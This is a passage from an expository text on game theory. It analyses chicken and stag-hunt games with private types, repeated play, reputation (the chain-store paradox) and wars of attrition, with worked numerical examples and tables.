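| 5 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

In the stag hunt, everyone could end up playing hawk if there were no dominant doves. This cannot happen in chicken when the two players are evenly matched, because if everyone played hawk, every type below 2 would do better by playing dove. For example, when types are uniform on [0.1, 2.5], there are no dominant doves, but only 57% of players choose hawk.

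For the same reason, chicken dampens a general rise in hostility. If both players' types shift up by 0.3, to [−0.2, 2.8], the share of hawks rises from 50% to 56%. It would have risen to 60% at the old cutoff, but players become more cautious when their opponents are more hostile.

### When only one equilibrium is left

For independent types, Baliga and Sjöström's condition for a unique equilibrium is that the density of h is everywhere below 1/(c − d). This is the stag hunt condition with the sign of the difference reversed. The slope of the best reply is then between −1 and 0. With types on [−0.5, 2.5], the density is 1/3 and the slope is −2/3. If player 1 raises her cutoff by 0.3, player 2 lowers his by only 0.2, and further responses shrink toward zero.

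The other equilibria are easy to miss when the condition fails. As h* rises, the left side of the cutoff equation rises and the right side falls, so the players can share at most one cutoff. Solving for a shared cutoff is enough to find every equilibrium between identical players in the stag hunt, but in chicken it misses the equilibria in which identical players can have different cutoffs.

Suppose h is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 for 90% of players and between −0.5 and 2.5 for the other 10%. In one equilibrium, both players use a cutoff of 1. In another, the cutoffs are about 1.96 and 0.04, so one player plays hawk less than 2% of the time and the other about 98%. A third equilibrium swaps their roles. Both kinds of dominant type exist, but they are too rare to determine how everyone else plays.

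When types are so alike, a small error about the other player's cutoff can also undo the shared cutoff. With h uniform on [0.99, 1.01], suppose player 2 thinks that player 1's cutoff is 1.001 instead of 1. He then expects a hawk 45% of the time instead of 50%, and all his types prefer hawk. If player 1 foresees this, all her types prefer dove. Purification therefore offers a sensible interpretation of the coin-tossing equilibrium, but it gives the players little reason to expect that equilibrium.

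Baliga and Sjöström (2019) point out in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that uncertainty about only one player may not be enough to give a unique equilibrium either. Let player 2's type be uniform on [−0.5, 2.5] as before, but let everyone know that player 1 has h = 1. In one equilibrium, player 1 always plays dove, and player 2 plays hawk unless he is a dominant dove. In another, player 1 always plays hawk, and player 2 plays dove unless he is a dominant hawk. Both survive because player 1 has no dominant types from which the elimination could start.

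### Why affiliation hurts

Deterrence by fear works only if weak types worry about meeting strong ones. If types are affiliated, a player with h = 0.2 expects a weak opponent and so has less reason to back down, while a player with a high h expects a strong opponent and has less reason to be bold.

Very high correlation restores a single equilibrium in the stag hunt, as in the global game, but not in chicken. Suppose each player's h is a common value plus private noise of at most 0.1 in either direction, with both parts uniformly distributed and the common value spread over a wide range. In either game, if the players share a cutoff, a player whose h is at that cutoff expects the other to play hawk with probability one half. In the stag hunt, the threat to uniqueness is that both players might lower their cutoffs together. But a player at the new cutoff would still expect a hawk with probability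 one half and would have a lower h, so would prefer dove, which pushes the cutoffs back up.

In chicken, the problem arises when the players' cutoffs move apart. Let c − d = 2, and suppose player 1's cutoff rises from 1 to 1.1 while player 2's falls to 0.9. If player 1 has h = 1.1, she knows that player 2's h is at least 0.9, so she is sure to face a hawk and strictly prefers dove. If player 2 has h = 0.9, he knows that player 1's h is at most 1.1, so he is sure to face a dove and strictly prefers hawk. Both players therefore want to move their cutoffs further apart. If types were instead independent on [−0.5, 2.5], player 1 would expect a hawk only 53% of the time after the same shift, and at h = 1.1 she would return to playing hawk.

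The formal conditions for a single equilibrium reflect the same difference. Let F(s|t) be the probability that the other player's h is at most s when one's own is t. For the stag hunt, Baliga and Sjöström require that the rate at which F rises with s, plus the rate at which it changes with t, be below 1/(d − c). Affiliation makes the second rate negative, which offsets the first. For chicken they subtract the second rate, so affiliation makes the condition harder to meet. In their example with uniform noise, noise of more than 2(c − d) in either direction guarantees a single equilibrium, and noise of less than (c − d)/8 allows several. With c − d = 2, those limits are 4 and 0.25.

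Affiliation can also produce equilibria without cutoffs. In one equilibrium with noise of 0.1, player 1 plays hawk only when her h is above 1, while player 2 plays hawk only when his h is between 0 and 1 or above 2. At h = 0.5, player 2 plays hawk because he knows that player 1's h is too low for her to do so, and at h = 1.5 he plays dove because he knows that she will play hawk. This cannot happen with independent types, because every type of a player then faces the same chance that the opponent plays hawk. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this kind of multiplicity may limit the model's usefulness when types are closely related.

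### When one player is known to be more hostile

A known difference between the players can settle who backs down. If player 1's type is still uniform on [−0.5, 2.5] but player 2's is uniform on [−0.2, 2.8], and both players know this, player 1's cutoff rises to 1.36 and player 2's falls to 0.76. When both have h = 1, player 1 swerves and player 2 drives straight.

This is the opposite of the stag hunt, where the player with the more peaceful reputation had the lower cutoff. In both games that player expects more hawks than the other does, but the best response to a hawk is hawk in the stag hunt and dove in chicken.

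The difference in hostility also has a larger effect in equilibrium. At the old cutoff of 1, player 2 would have played hawk 60% of the time and player 1 50%. After each adjusts to the other, they play hawk 68% and 38% of the time. Player 1's expected payoff falls from −0.125 to −0.46, although her own preferences have not changed. Crashes rise only from 25% to 26%. In the coin-tossing equilibrium with known values of h = 1 and h = 1.3, the less hostile player would play hawk more often, 65% of the time compared with 50%. Under wide uncertainty, the more hostile player plays hawk more often, which is surely the more believable prediction.

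If player 1 can't be a dominant hawk and player 2 can't be a dominant dove, the process can continue until it determines what every type does. With types on [−1, 1.9] for player 1 and [0.1, 3] for player 2, the only equilibrium is for player 1 always to swerve and player 2 always to drive on, so they never crash.

When types are nearly identical, even a small known difference can be decisive. If a fixed amount k is added to player 2's h in the case with noise of 0.1, Baliga and Sjöström's results give several equilibria when k is below 0.16, but only one when k is above 0.2. In that equilibrium, player 2 plays hawk at any h above 0, and player 1 plays hawk only if she is a dominant hawk. With k = 0.25, a player 1 whose h is just below 2 knows that player 2's h is above 2, so she swerves. A player 2 whose h is just below 2 knows he may face such an opponent, so he plays hawk. The same reasoning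 then applies to successively lower types until it covers every type between 0 and 2.

*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Harrison and Jara-Moroni, 2021) extends this kind of result to games with any number of players, each with two actions. When the players' payoffs differ, a single equilibrium remains as the noise shrinks to zero, and the payoff differences determine the order of the cutoffs.

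### Raising the cost of conflict

In the matrix with c and d, crashes become less frequent when they are made worse. If c rises from 3 to 3.5 and types are uniform on [−0.5, 2.5], the share of hawks falls from 50% to 45%, and crashes fall from 25% to 21% of meetings. The prize for a lone hawk is fixed in this matrix, but in a real dispute the amount one side can demand may depend on how much the other fears a fight.

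Baliga and Sjöström's 2019 model includes this effect. Two players each hold part of a disputed territory, and each may challenge the status quo by claiming more. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede the claim or fight. A conflict costs each side φ, and the winner takes everything. If the players are evenly matched, each wins with probability 1/2 when both have challenged, but a lone challenger wins a fight with probability 1/2 + θ, where θ is the first-mover advantage. The private type is now the cost of challenging, which can be negative if a leader gains at home from looking tough.

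A player who challenges does best to make the largest claim that the other side would concede. The game therefore reduces to two actions, hawk (making that claim) and dove (not challenging), and conflict occurs only when both players choose hawk.

When φ rises for both players, a clash becomes worse, but so does conceding, because a challenger can demand more. As long as the conceding player keeps something, the challenger leaves them a share worth exactly as much as fighting back, so a higher φ lowers the payoffs from clashing and conceding equally. The gain from playing hawk therefore stays the same against a hawk but increases against a dove, who gives up more land. As a result, challenges and conflict both become more common.

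This stops when the conceding player has nothing left to give, which for evenly matched players happens at φ + θ = 1/2. Beyond that point, a higher cost only makes clashes worse, and both challenges and conflicts become rarer. To see the size of the effect, suppose a share x of the territory is worth 1.2x − 0.2x², θ = 0.1, and the cost of a challenge is uniform on [−0.5, 0.5].

| Cost of conflict φ | Share left to a player who concedes | Players who challenge | Chance of conflict |
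|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 65% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 54% | 29% |

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain some of the provocations and proxy wars of the Cold War. In their account, Khrushchev helped the Cuban revolution in 1960 because he was convinced that the United States would back down rather than risk a major war. The example is suggestive, but testing the model would also require a measure of how much each side was prepared to concede.

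In the same model, a dispute resembles chicken when conflict causes large losses or when moving first brings no military advantage. If the losses are small, the first-mover advantage is large, and the players care more about keeping their own land than about gaining the other's, their actions are strategic complements, as in a stag hunt. If they would rather gamble on gaining land, perhaps because the territory is a matter of national prestige and hard to divide, the game resembles chicken regardless of how large the losses from conflict are.

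By contrast, in a simplified version where the players hold equal shares and are equally strong, Baliga and Sjöström find that lowering the cost for only one side, for example with a missile shield, makes the opponent less likely to challenge whenever the opponent's actions are strategic substitutes. If the protected player would otherwise concede everything, the shield makes her more willing to challenge, so the opponent backs down. If she would concede only part of her land, the shield reduces that part, so the opponent has less to gain from challenging.

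### Checking a claimed equilibrium

Suppose c − d = 2, types are independent and uniform on [0.2, 1.8], and players choose hawk when h is above 1. Each player then chooses hawk with probability 1/2, so a player with h = 1 would gain 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 by choosing hawk over dove. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one.

The next step is to check for dominant types. There are none here, because nobody has an h below 0 or above 2, so there are also two equilibria in which one player always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. In general, "player 1 always hawk, player 2 always dove" is an equilibrium whenever player 1 can't be a dominant dove and player 2 can't be a dominant hawk.

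If dominant types exist, the steepest slope of the best reply is the highest density of h times c − d. A slope below 1 guarantees a single equilibrium when types are independent. In this example the slope is 0.625 × 2 = 1.25, so the guarantee fails. Whenever it fails, the players may have different cutoffs, so the two best-reply equations have to be solved separately.

The last step is to check whether the types are independent. If they are, every equilibrium uses cutoffs. If they are affiliated, the solver needs to calculate h − (c − d)p for every type, using that type's own beliefs about p, because a plan can be right at the cutoff but wrong for a more hostile player who expects a more hostile opponent. The solver then also needs to try plans in which some moderate types play hawk and more hostile ones back down.

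## Playing stag hunt again when types are fixed

In a single round of stag hunt, a player who plays dove against a hawk takes a loss and gains nothing from it. If the two will meet again and their types stay the same, she also learns something about her partner. If he is willing to cooperate, playing dove also reassures him that it is safe to keep cooperating. These effects can make dove worth playing in the first round even when the immediate payoff alone would not.

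### How much trust a first dove needs

Suppose c = 1, d = 3 and a player has h = −1. Her partner is cooperative with probability p and otherwise always plays hawk. In a single round, her payoff from dove is 1 lower than from hawk if she meets a hawk and 1 higher if she meets a dove, so she should play dove only if p is at least 1/2.

Now let the game continue without end, and suppose that a cooperative partner uses a trigger strategy, playing dove until someone plays hawk and hawk from then on. The risk of a first dove is still only 1, because after meeting one hawk she knows her partner's type and plays hawk herself. But if he is cooperative, she now gains 1 in the first round and 2 in every later round, where she gets 0 instead of the −2 from mutual hawk. She should play dove if

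p(1 + 2δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ (1 − δ)/2.

At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.05, a tenth of its single-round value. Most of this drop occurs even when the game is finite. With the same δ, the threshold is 0.26 with two rounds and 0.08 with ten.

The low threshold depends on both learning and reassurance. If she could not react to what she learned and had to play dove forever or hawk forever, dove would be worth playing only if p were at least 0.34. If she could react, but a cooperative partner would overlook a first hawk, she could open with hawk and switch to dove in the second round if he had played dove. The threshold for opening with dove would then be 1/2 again. So she has less reason to risk opening with dove when her partner is known to be forgiving.

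The trigger strategy also has a weakness, which is that the players may agree to call off the punishment. Neither gains by stopping alone, but each loses 2 in every round that both play hawk, so both would be glad to stop together. If a player expects such an agreement, the threat does much less to deter her.

### Dominant hawks who keep the peace

In stag hunt, as in chicken, a dominant hawk (here, one with h above 0) may keep the peace in a long relationship. If he is sure that his partner is cooperative, he earns an average of h − δc by breaking the peace and 0 by keeping it, so he keeps it if h is at most δc. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, he keeps it for any h up to 0.9.

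If he is not sure, he needs more trust than a peaceful player does. The general threshold is

p ≥ (1 − δ)(h + d − c) / [δc − h + (1 − δ)(h + d − c)].

| h | Trust needed in one round | Trust needed in endless play, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | never plays dove | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | never plays dove | 0.74 |

Repeated play can prevent the spiral of fear that arises in a single round, such as the one that makes everyone play hawk when types are uniform on [−1.9, 0.2]. If the game repeats forever, with c = 1 and δ of at least 0.2, even the most hostile of these types has an h of at most δc, so there is an equilibrium in which every type plays dove in every round. There is also an equilibrium in which every type always plays hawk.

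A known last round undermines the peaceful equilibrium. In that round, players with h above 0 are dominant hawks again. If everyone has played dove until then, nobody has learned who the dominant hawks are, so the same fear makes everyone play hawk. Since everyone will play hawk in the last round anyway, playing hawk in the round before can no longer be punished. To avoid this, some players have to reveal their types earlier.

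### One more round

*Stag Hunt with unknown outside options* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zhao, 2020) shows how this can happen with only two rounds. In its game, two doves get 1 each and a lone dove gets 0. A hawk gets a private amount w, whatever the other player does. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the usual matrix with h = w − 1, c = 0 and d = 1. The players' values of w are independent and, in the main example, uniform between 0 and 1.1.

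About 9% of players have w above 1 and are dominant hawks, and there are no dominant doves. In a single round, the cutoff must satisfy w = F(w). Here F(w) = w/1.1, so the only solution is w = 0 and everyone plays hawk.

With a second round, there is an equilibrium in which players whose w is at most some cutoff a start with dove. What they do in the second round depends on the first:

- If both played dove, both play dove again.
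- If only one played dove, that player tries dove again, and the other switches to dove unless he is a dominant hawk.
- If both played hawk, both play hawk again.

The cutoff a is the value of w at which a player is indifferent between the two opening moves. In the first round, a player with w = a gets an expected payoff of F(a) from dove and a payoff of a from hawk, so she gets a − F(a) less in that round by playing dove.

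Her opening move makes no difference to her second-round payoff if her partner opens with dove, because he will play dove again anyway and she will get 1. It matters if he opens with hawk. If she played dove, he switches to dove unless he is a dominant hawk. The chance that he opens with hawk and then switches is F(1) − F(a), and in that case she gets 1. If she also opened with hawk, both play hawk again and she gets a. So the cutoff solves

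a − F(a) = δ[F(1) − F(a) − a(1 − F(a))].

When w is uniform between 0 and B, this becomes δa² − [δ(1 + B) + B − 1]a + δ = 0. With B = 1.1 and δ = 0.9, the solution is a = 0.634, and about 58% of players open with dove. In the table, a δ of 0.1 can represent a 10% chance of a second round.

| Highest w | Dominant hawks | Open with dove, δ = 0.9 | Open with dove, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 25% | 9% |
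| 1.1 | 9% | 58% | 33% |
| 1.01 | 1% | 86% | 71% |

Even a small chance of a second round has a large effect when there are few dominant hawks, because players then lose almost nothing by playing dove in the first round. With B = 1.01 and δ = 0.9, the player at the cutoff loses less than 0.01 by opening with dove. In the single-round spiral, many players each have only a slight reason to prefer hawk, so a slight reason to play dove can stop the spiral.

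### Why a refused player tries again

A player whose dove met a hawk in the first round has a better chance of meeting a dove in the second. With B = 1.1 and δ = 0.9, her chance rises from 58% to 79%. A partner who opened with hawk has a w above 0.634, and 79% of such partners have a w below 1. They saw her play dove, so they know that her w is at most 0.634 and that she will play dove again, and those with a w below 1 do better by joining her. At those odds, trying again is worthwhile for anyone with a w below 0.79, which includes everyone who opened with dove.

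This result does not depend on the particular numbers. The player at the cutoff loses in the first round by opening with dove, so she does it only if she expects to gain in the second, and that gain can come only from trying again after a refusal.

In this equilibrium, both players play dove in 33% of pairs in the first round and 72% in the second. Many of those who played hawk in the first round were therefore willing to cooperate but wanted the other player to do so first. Jelnov and colleagues also extend the equilibrium to longer games, in which players play dove from the third round on only if both did in the second. With ten rounds and the same B and δ, about 76% of players play dove in the first round.

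In another equilibrium, there are no second chances, and players play dove in the second round only if both did so in the first. The cutoff is then (1 + δ − B)/δ, or 0.89 in the example, so 81% of players open with dove. In each round, both players play dove in 65% of pairs. Players can no longer wait for the other to play dove first, so more of them take the risk in the first round. But if one opens with dove and the other with hawk, both play hawk in the second round, even if both would have liked to cooperate.

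A second round makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because everyone playing hawk is still an equilibrium. If players ignore a lone dove and play hawk again, nobody has a reason to play dove.

The equilibrium with second chances can also fail if hawks earn an extra amount, c in the matrix, from meeting doves, as a country might if it armed while its rival did not. Jelnov and colleagues compare two games with δ = 0.9 in which 46% of players are dominant hawks. When the highest possible w is 1.2 and c is 0.35, the player at the cutoff has w = 0.25, and trying again is worthwhile for players with w up to 0.27. When the highest possible w is 1.02 and c is 0.4475, the player at the cutoff has w = 0.24, but trying again is worthwhile only up to 0.22. She would give up after a refusal, and a partner who expected this would have no reason to switch. So the share of dominant hawks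 alone does not determine whether the equilibrium exists.

Near-universal cooperation also requires the distribution of w to be close to uniform. Suppose instead that F(w) = (w/B)², so that high values are more common. At δ = 0.9, even as B falls to 1 and dominant hawks disappear, the cutoff approaches only 0.59, and about 35% of players open with dove. Types must also be fixed, because otherwise playing dove in the first round would be no evidence of what a player wanted in the second round.

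### A small chance of a stubborn partner

Everyone playing hawk remains an equilibrium in the two-round game because nothing determines what players should conclude if one player chooses dove. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, fills this gap by adding a tiny chance that a player must make the same move in every round.

In the two-round game, suppose there is a tiny chance that a player can play only dove. If everyone else is supposed to play hawk, anyone who plays dove in the first round must be one of these constrained players, so a partner with a w below 1 should play dove in the second. Other players can exploit this by playing dove twice. With B = 1.1 and δ = 0.9, they get 0 in the first round and 1 in the second with probability 91%, which is worth 0.82 after discounting. Playing hawk twice is worth 1.9w. Anyone with a w below 0.43 gains by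 pretending to be constrained, so it is no longer an equilibrium for all unconstrained players to play hawk.

The same pretence works in the endless game with c = 1, d = 3 and h = −1, but it requires more trust than the 0.05 found earlier. A player who breaks a pattern of mutual hawk will certainly meet a hawk in the first round, and she must play dove again in the second before she sees whether her partner has responded. At δ = 0.9, breaking the pattern is worthwhile if the chance that he is willing to respond is at least 0.10.

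Rasmusen's own game has a range of outcomes instead of two. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 in every round. If the numbers match, both players earn that number, and if they differ, both lose. Suppose each player loses 500 when the numbers differ, the game lasts 20 rounds, and both players are stuck on 5, which earns them 100 each in total. A player who switches to 100 loses 500 once, but her partner concludes that she is constrained to play 100 and switches too. She then earns 1,900 over the other 19 rounds, for a total of 1,400.

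This rules out any equilibrium in which the players repeat a number below 70, since 20 × 70 = 1,400. (Rasmusen gives the limit as 92.5, which would be correct if the payoff from a mismatch were −50.) As the game gets longer, the limit approaches 100. Rasmusen proves that in a long enough game without discounting, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise has an average payoff close to the best possible.

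The partner goes along with the pretence because following the stubborn player makes him better off too. With more players this may no longer be true. If four players are stuck on 5 and one switches to 100, the other three may do better by staying together at 5, even if they are sure she will never switch back. Rasmusen shows that the result can still hold if there is a definite probability, however small, that any given player is constrained to play 100. A player who switches is then gambling that another player is constrained, and the game has to be much longer to make the gamble worthwhile.

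The pretence can also do harm when the players prefer different equilibria. Rasmusen's example is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple wants to spend the evening together but he prefers a prizefight and she prefers the ballet. Suppose each gets 2 at their own favorite, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they go separately. In a long game, each can now gain by pretending to be stubborn, so neither "always the prizefight" nor "always the ballet" is an equilibrium. Of the three equilibria that repeat a single-round equilibrium, only the randomising one remains an equilibrium. It gives each player an average of 2/3 per round, less than the 1 either would get by always giving in.

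### Starting small

So far, a player who pretended to be peaceful had good reason to stay peaceful. A player whose h is above δc might pretend only in order to attack later. When the stakes are constant, he gains nothing by waiting. With h = 2 and c = 1, he gets 2 in the round when he attacks a cooperative partner and 1 in each round after that, so waiting only postpones the 2. But if every first-round payoff is a tenth of its normal size, attacking at once gives him 0.2 in the first round and 1 in the second, while waiting gives him 0 and then 2. At δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and attacking at once is worth 1.1. A low-stakes trial therefore reveals little if everyone knows that the stakes are about to rise sharply.

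*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who both have private types and jointly set the stakes of their relationship over time. *Essays on Reputation Dynamics in Agency Relationships, Venture Capital Markets* (Hua, 2024) includes a later version, written with Watson, in which only one side has a private type. In each round of this version, one player decides how much to entrust to the other, who cooperates or betrays, and betrayal ends the relationship.

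Suppose that at full stakes, each round of cooperation gives both players 1. If one player betrays the other, the trusting player loses 30 and the betrayer gains a private amount x. Lower stakes shrink all these payoffs in proportion. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, permanent cooperation at full stakes is worth a discounted total of 10, so types with x up to 10 can be trustworthy, while those with a higher x will betray at some point.

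If the only choices are full stakes or nothing, a player with x = 20 betrays immediately. The trusting player then risks 30 to gain 10 and needs to be at least 75% sure that her partner is trustworthy. If she can start with smaller stakes, she can lose less while finding out whether he is, provided the stakes rise slowly enough. A player with x = 20 who waits one round gains 1 unit of cooperation at the current stakes and can then betray at the next round's stakes. He is willing to betray now only if the next stakes are at most (x − 1)/(δx) times the current ones, here 19/18, an increase of 5.6%.

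The most tempted types betray first. They are also the least patient, so the stakes can rise by 7.4% per round when the type deciding whether to betray has x = 30, but by only 1.9% when that type has x = 12. Once all the untrustworthy types have gone, the stakes stay at their maximum.

Hua proves that some cooperation is possible however few trustworthy types there are. Suppose only 1% of partners are trustworthy and the rest have x close to 20. If the stakes rise by 5.6% per round, the untrustworthy partners hardly care which round they betray in, so their betrayals can be spread out. The trusting player breaks even in a round if one partner in 31 betrays, since she gains 1 from each of the other 30 and loses 30 once. At that rate, it takes about 140 rounds to remove the untrustworthy partners, and the stakes have to start at about 1/2,000 of their maximum. At δ = 0.9, full cooperation 140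 rounds away is worth almost nothing today.

A schedule of this kind also has to hold up when a player would rather change it partway through. In one of Hua's examples, all the untrustworthy types betray in the first round, yet the stakes do not reach their maximum until the thirtieth. After one round of cooperation, the trusting player knows that her partner is trustworthy and would like to raise the stakes to the maximum immediately. But if untrustworthy types expected her to do that, they would wait to betray until she did. In another example, all the untrustworthy types wait until the thirtieth round to betray, and at that point the trusting player would prefer to keep the stakes at their previous level.

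Hua therefore looks for equilibria that the trusting player would never want to revise in either way. The stakes in these equilibria rise gradually until the last untrustworthy type has betrayed. Several such equilibria can exist, but they converge to a single path as the rounds become very short. *Starting Small and Commitment* studies the best equilibria for the partners when both have private types and finds that the types separate quickly, unlike in the outcome that Watson's renegotiation condition selects. So partners who can commit to a schedule may learn each other's types sooner than partners who are free to revise it.

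Experiments support starting small, at least over short horizons. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2005) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with the total stakes fixed but divided differently between the two rounds. Keeping most of the stakes for the second round worked best. Standard theory predicts no cooperation in either round if everyone cares only about the money, so the result depends on subjects' private taste for cooperation, which is a hidden type. Hua describes an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which play had no fixed end. Subjects who knew very little about their partners built trust when they could start small and raise the stakes gradually.

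## Playing chicken again when types are fixed

Players gain from seeming peaceful in repeated stag hunt, but from seeming tough in repeated chicken, because the best reply to a hawk is dove. Suppose c = 3 and d = 1. Most players are normal, with h = 1, but a few are tough and always play hawk. While both play hawk, a normal player gets −2 a round. She gets 1 a round if the other player gives way for good, and −1 if she gives way herself.

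A tough player never plays dove, so playing dove even once proves that a player is normal. After that, the other player has little reason to give way, so normal players imitate tough ones. When two normal players meet, both play hawk and each waits for the other to yield, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

The chance of meeting a tough player also undermines the peace agreement described earlier, in which two players with h = 1 play dove under the threat of lasting punishment. Suppose 10% of players are tough and every normal player plans to keep the peace. A normal player will then conclude that anyone who plays hawk in the first round is tough, and will give way because punishing a tough player would leave her worse off. A normal player who opens with hawk can therefore get 1 a round against nine opponents in ten, instead of the 0 she would get by keeping the peace.

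A player can be tough without having unusual preferences. A dominant hawk with h = 2.5 gets −0.5 a round by fighting forever and −1 by giving way, so he would also fight to the end. The threshold found earlier, h = 29 at δ = 0.9, was much higher because playing dove once might have won the other player over, whereas here it only encourages the other player to keep playing hawk.

### The chain store

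The idea that a small doubt about a player's type can support a reputation comes from a model of business competition. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to enter. If the competitor enters, the store either shares the market or fights a price war. The competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the store shares, and b − 1 if it enters and the store fights, where b is between 0 and 1. The store gets 0 if it shares, −1 if it fights, and a, which is more than 1, if the competitor stays out.

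The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that the store can't deter anyone if everyone knows all this. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it shares. The competitor in the second-to-last town knows that nothing done there will affect the last town, so it enters as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this a paradox, because one would expect a store to fight early competitors to scare off later ones.

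Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by adding a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. Suppose b = 1/2. A competitor then enters only if the chance of a fight is at most one half. If the store then fights, the probability that it enjoys fighting at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Starting from one in a thousand, this probability can double only nine times without exceeding 1. In equilibrium, only the last nine competitors ever risk entering, however many towns there are. With more than ten towns to go, even a store that dislikes fighting would fight any competitor who entered.

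Near the end, a store that dislikes fighting randomises. It fights just often enough that, after a fight, the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out.

This equilibrium is essentially the only one if a fight never makes competitors think the store is less likely to enjoy fighting. Without that condition, there are other equilibria, including one where even a store that enjoys fighting shares the market in the first of two towns, because the second competitor would take a fight as a sign that the store doesn't enjoy fighting. Kreps and Wilson reasonably reject such beliefs.

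They also report the economist Paul Milgrom's observation that the store can have a reputation even if every competitor knows that it dislikes fighting, as long as the competitors are unsure whether the others know this. Selten's argument requires the store's payoffs to be common knowledge, which is a strong assumption about any real rivalry.

### When both players may be tough

Kreps and Wilson then let the store face the same competitor repeatedly, and let the competitor be tough too, meaning that it would rather enter than stay out even if the store always fights. Both sides now have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson describe the result as a game of chicken in which each side has a small chance of giving in each round.

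The solution is much simpler in continuous time. In a contest of fixed length without discounting, both players' reputations for toughness have to reach certainty at the same moment. With a = 2 and b = 1/2, this requires the competitor's probability of being tough to equal the square root of the store's. For example, a store that is tough with probability 4% is evenly matched with a competitor that is tough with probability 20%.

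If the competitor has only a 10% probability of being tough, it stays out immediately half the time. If it enters, that probability rises to 20% and the fight begins. If neither side gives in, the fight can use up 96% of the available time before each is sure that the other is tough.

This happens only if both sides expect to meet again. When the store faces a series of identical competitors who each play once, Kreps and Wilson find that a weak first competitor nearly always stays out. It will not play again, so it has little reason to pretend to be strong.

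### Solving for the war of attrition

The same method solves repeated chicken without a known end. Suppose time is continuous, both players discount future payoffs at an interest rate r, and a player who yields plays dove against hawk from then on. A normal player gets h − c per unit of time while she keeps fighting and −d once she has yielded. Holding out a moment longer therefore gives her c − d − h less per unit of time than yielding. If her opponent yields during that moment, she gets h instead of −d forever, a gain with a present value of (h + d)/r.

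For her to be willing either to yield or to hold out, the cost must equal the gain multiplied by the rate at which her opponent yields. That rate is therefore

r(c − d − h)/(h + d),

where h is hers and not the opponent's. With c = 3, d = 1 and h = 1, it is r/2. This is the rate at which an opponent of unknown type yields, so as tough opponents become more likely, the normal ones have to yield faster to keep it constant.

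If an opponent is tough with probability z at the start of the fight, then by Bayes' rule this probability rises to z·e^(rt/2) after fighting for a time t. His reputation for toughness thus grows at the same rate, r/2, until it reaches 1, when every normal opponent has yielded.

Both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment. If player 1's reached it first, a normal player 2 would know that he faced a tough opponent and would yield at once. But if player 1 foresaw this, she would not have yielded just before that moment. A player can yield with positive probability, rather than at a steady rate, only at the start. Only one of them can do so, since if both did, each would prefer to wait an instant to see whether the other yielded.

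Let player 1 be tough with probability 0.02 and player 2 with probability 0.10. For their reputations to reach 1 together, player 1's must jump to 0.10 at the start. She therefore yields immediately with probability 0.8, and if she doesn't yield, her reputation rises to 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. The table shows the fight for r = 0.01 per round, or a δ of about 0.99.

| Rounds of fighting | Player 1 is tough | Player 2 is tough | Chance that they are still fighting |
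|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0.02 | 0.10 | |
| Just after the start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7.4% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.7% |
| 400 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.4% |
| 461 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |

The final 0.2% is the chance that both players are tough, in which case they fight forever.

A normal player 1 expects an average payoff of −1, because she is willing to yield at the start and would get −1 by doing so. A normal player 2 gets 1 if player 1 yields at the start. If she doesn't, he expects −1, because he is then willing to yield too. His expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

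| Player 1 is tough | Player 2 is tough | Player 1 yields at the start | Normal player 1 expects | Normal player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | never | −1 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 80% | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 80% | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 99% | −1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.10 | always | −1 | 1 |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, not their size. When the probabilities are equal, the losses from fighting cancel everything the normal players could hope to win. Both do as badly as if they had given way in every round, whereas with peace each would have received 0.

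The last row is the one-sided case, in which everyone knows that player 1 is normal. If she held out, player 2's reputation would eventually reach 1 and she would have to yield. Just before then, a normal player 2 would wait for her to yield, so she would gain nothing from the final stretch of fighting and should yield before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stretch, so she should yield at the start. This also explains why a player who has yielded once plays dove from then on.

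### A small difference in preferences

Suppose everyone knows that a normal player 1 has h = 1 and a normal player 2 has h = 1.2. Player 2 loses less by fighting and gains more by winning, so player 1 must yield more slowly to keep player 2 indifferent. Player 1 yields at a rate of 0.36r and player 2 at a rate of 0.5r. The coin-tossing equilibrium was odd in the same way, because the less hostile player chose hawk more often.

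Player 1's reputation grows more slowly, and this time a larger jump at the start of the game makes up for it. If each player is tough with probability 10%, she yields immediately 47% of the time. This rises to 85% if the probability is one in a thousand, and 98% if it is one in a million. As tough players become rare, even a modest difference in h settles the contest almost immediately.

Abreu and Gul (2000) found a similar pattern in *Bargaining and Reputation*. In their model, two people divide a sum of money, and each may be an inflexible type who insists on a fixed share. The game again becomes a war of attrition with a single equilibrium when the players can make offers frequently. Delay disappears as inflexible types become rare. If there are enough different inflexible types to imitate, the players' payoffs are inversely proportional to their interest rates. A player with a rate of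 5% would get two thirds of the money against one with a rate of 10%.

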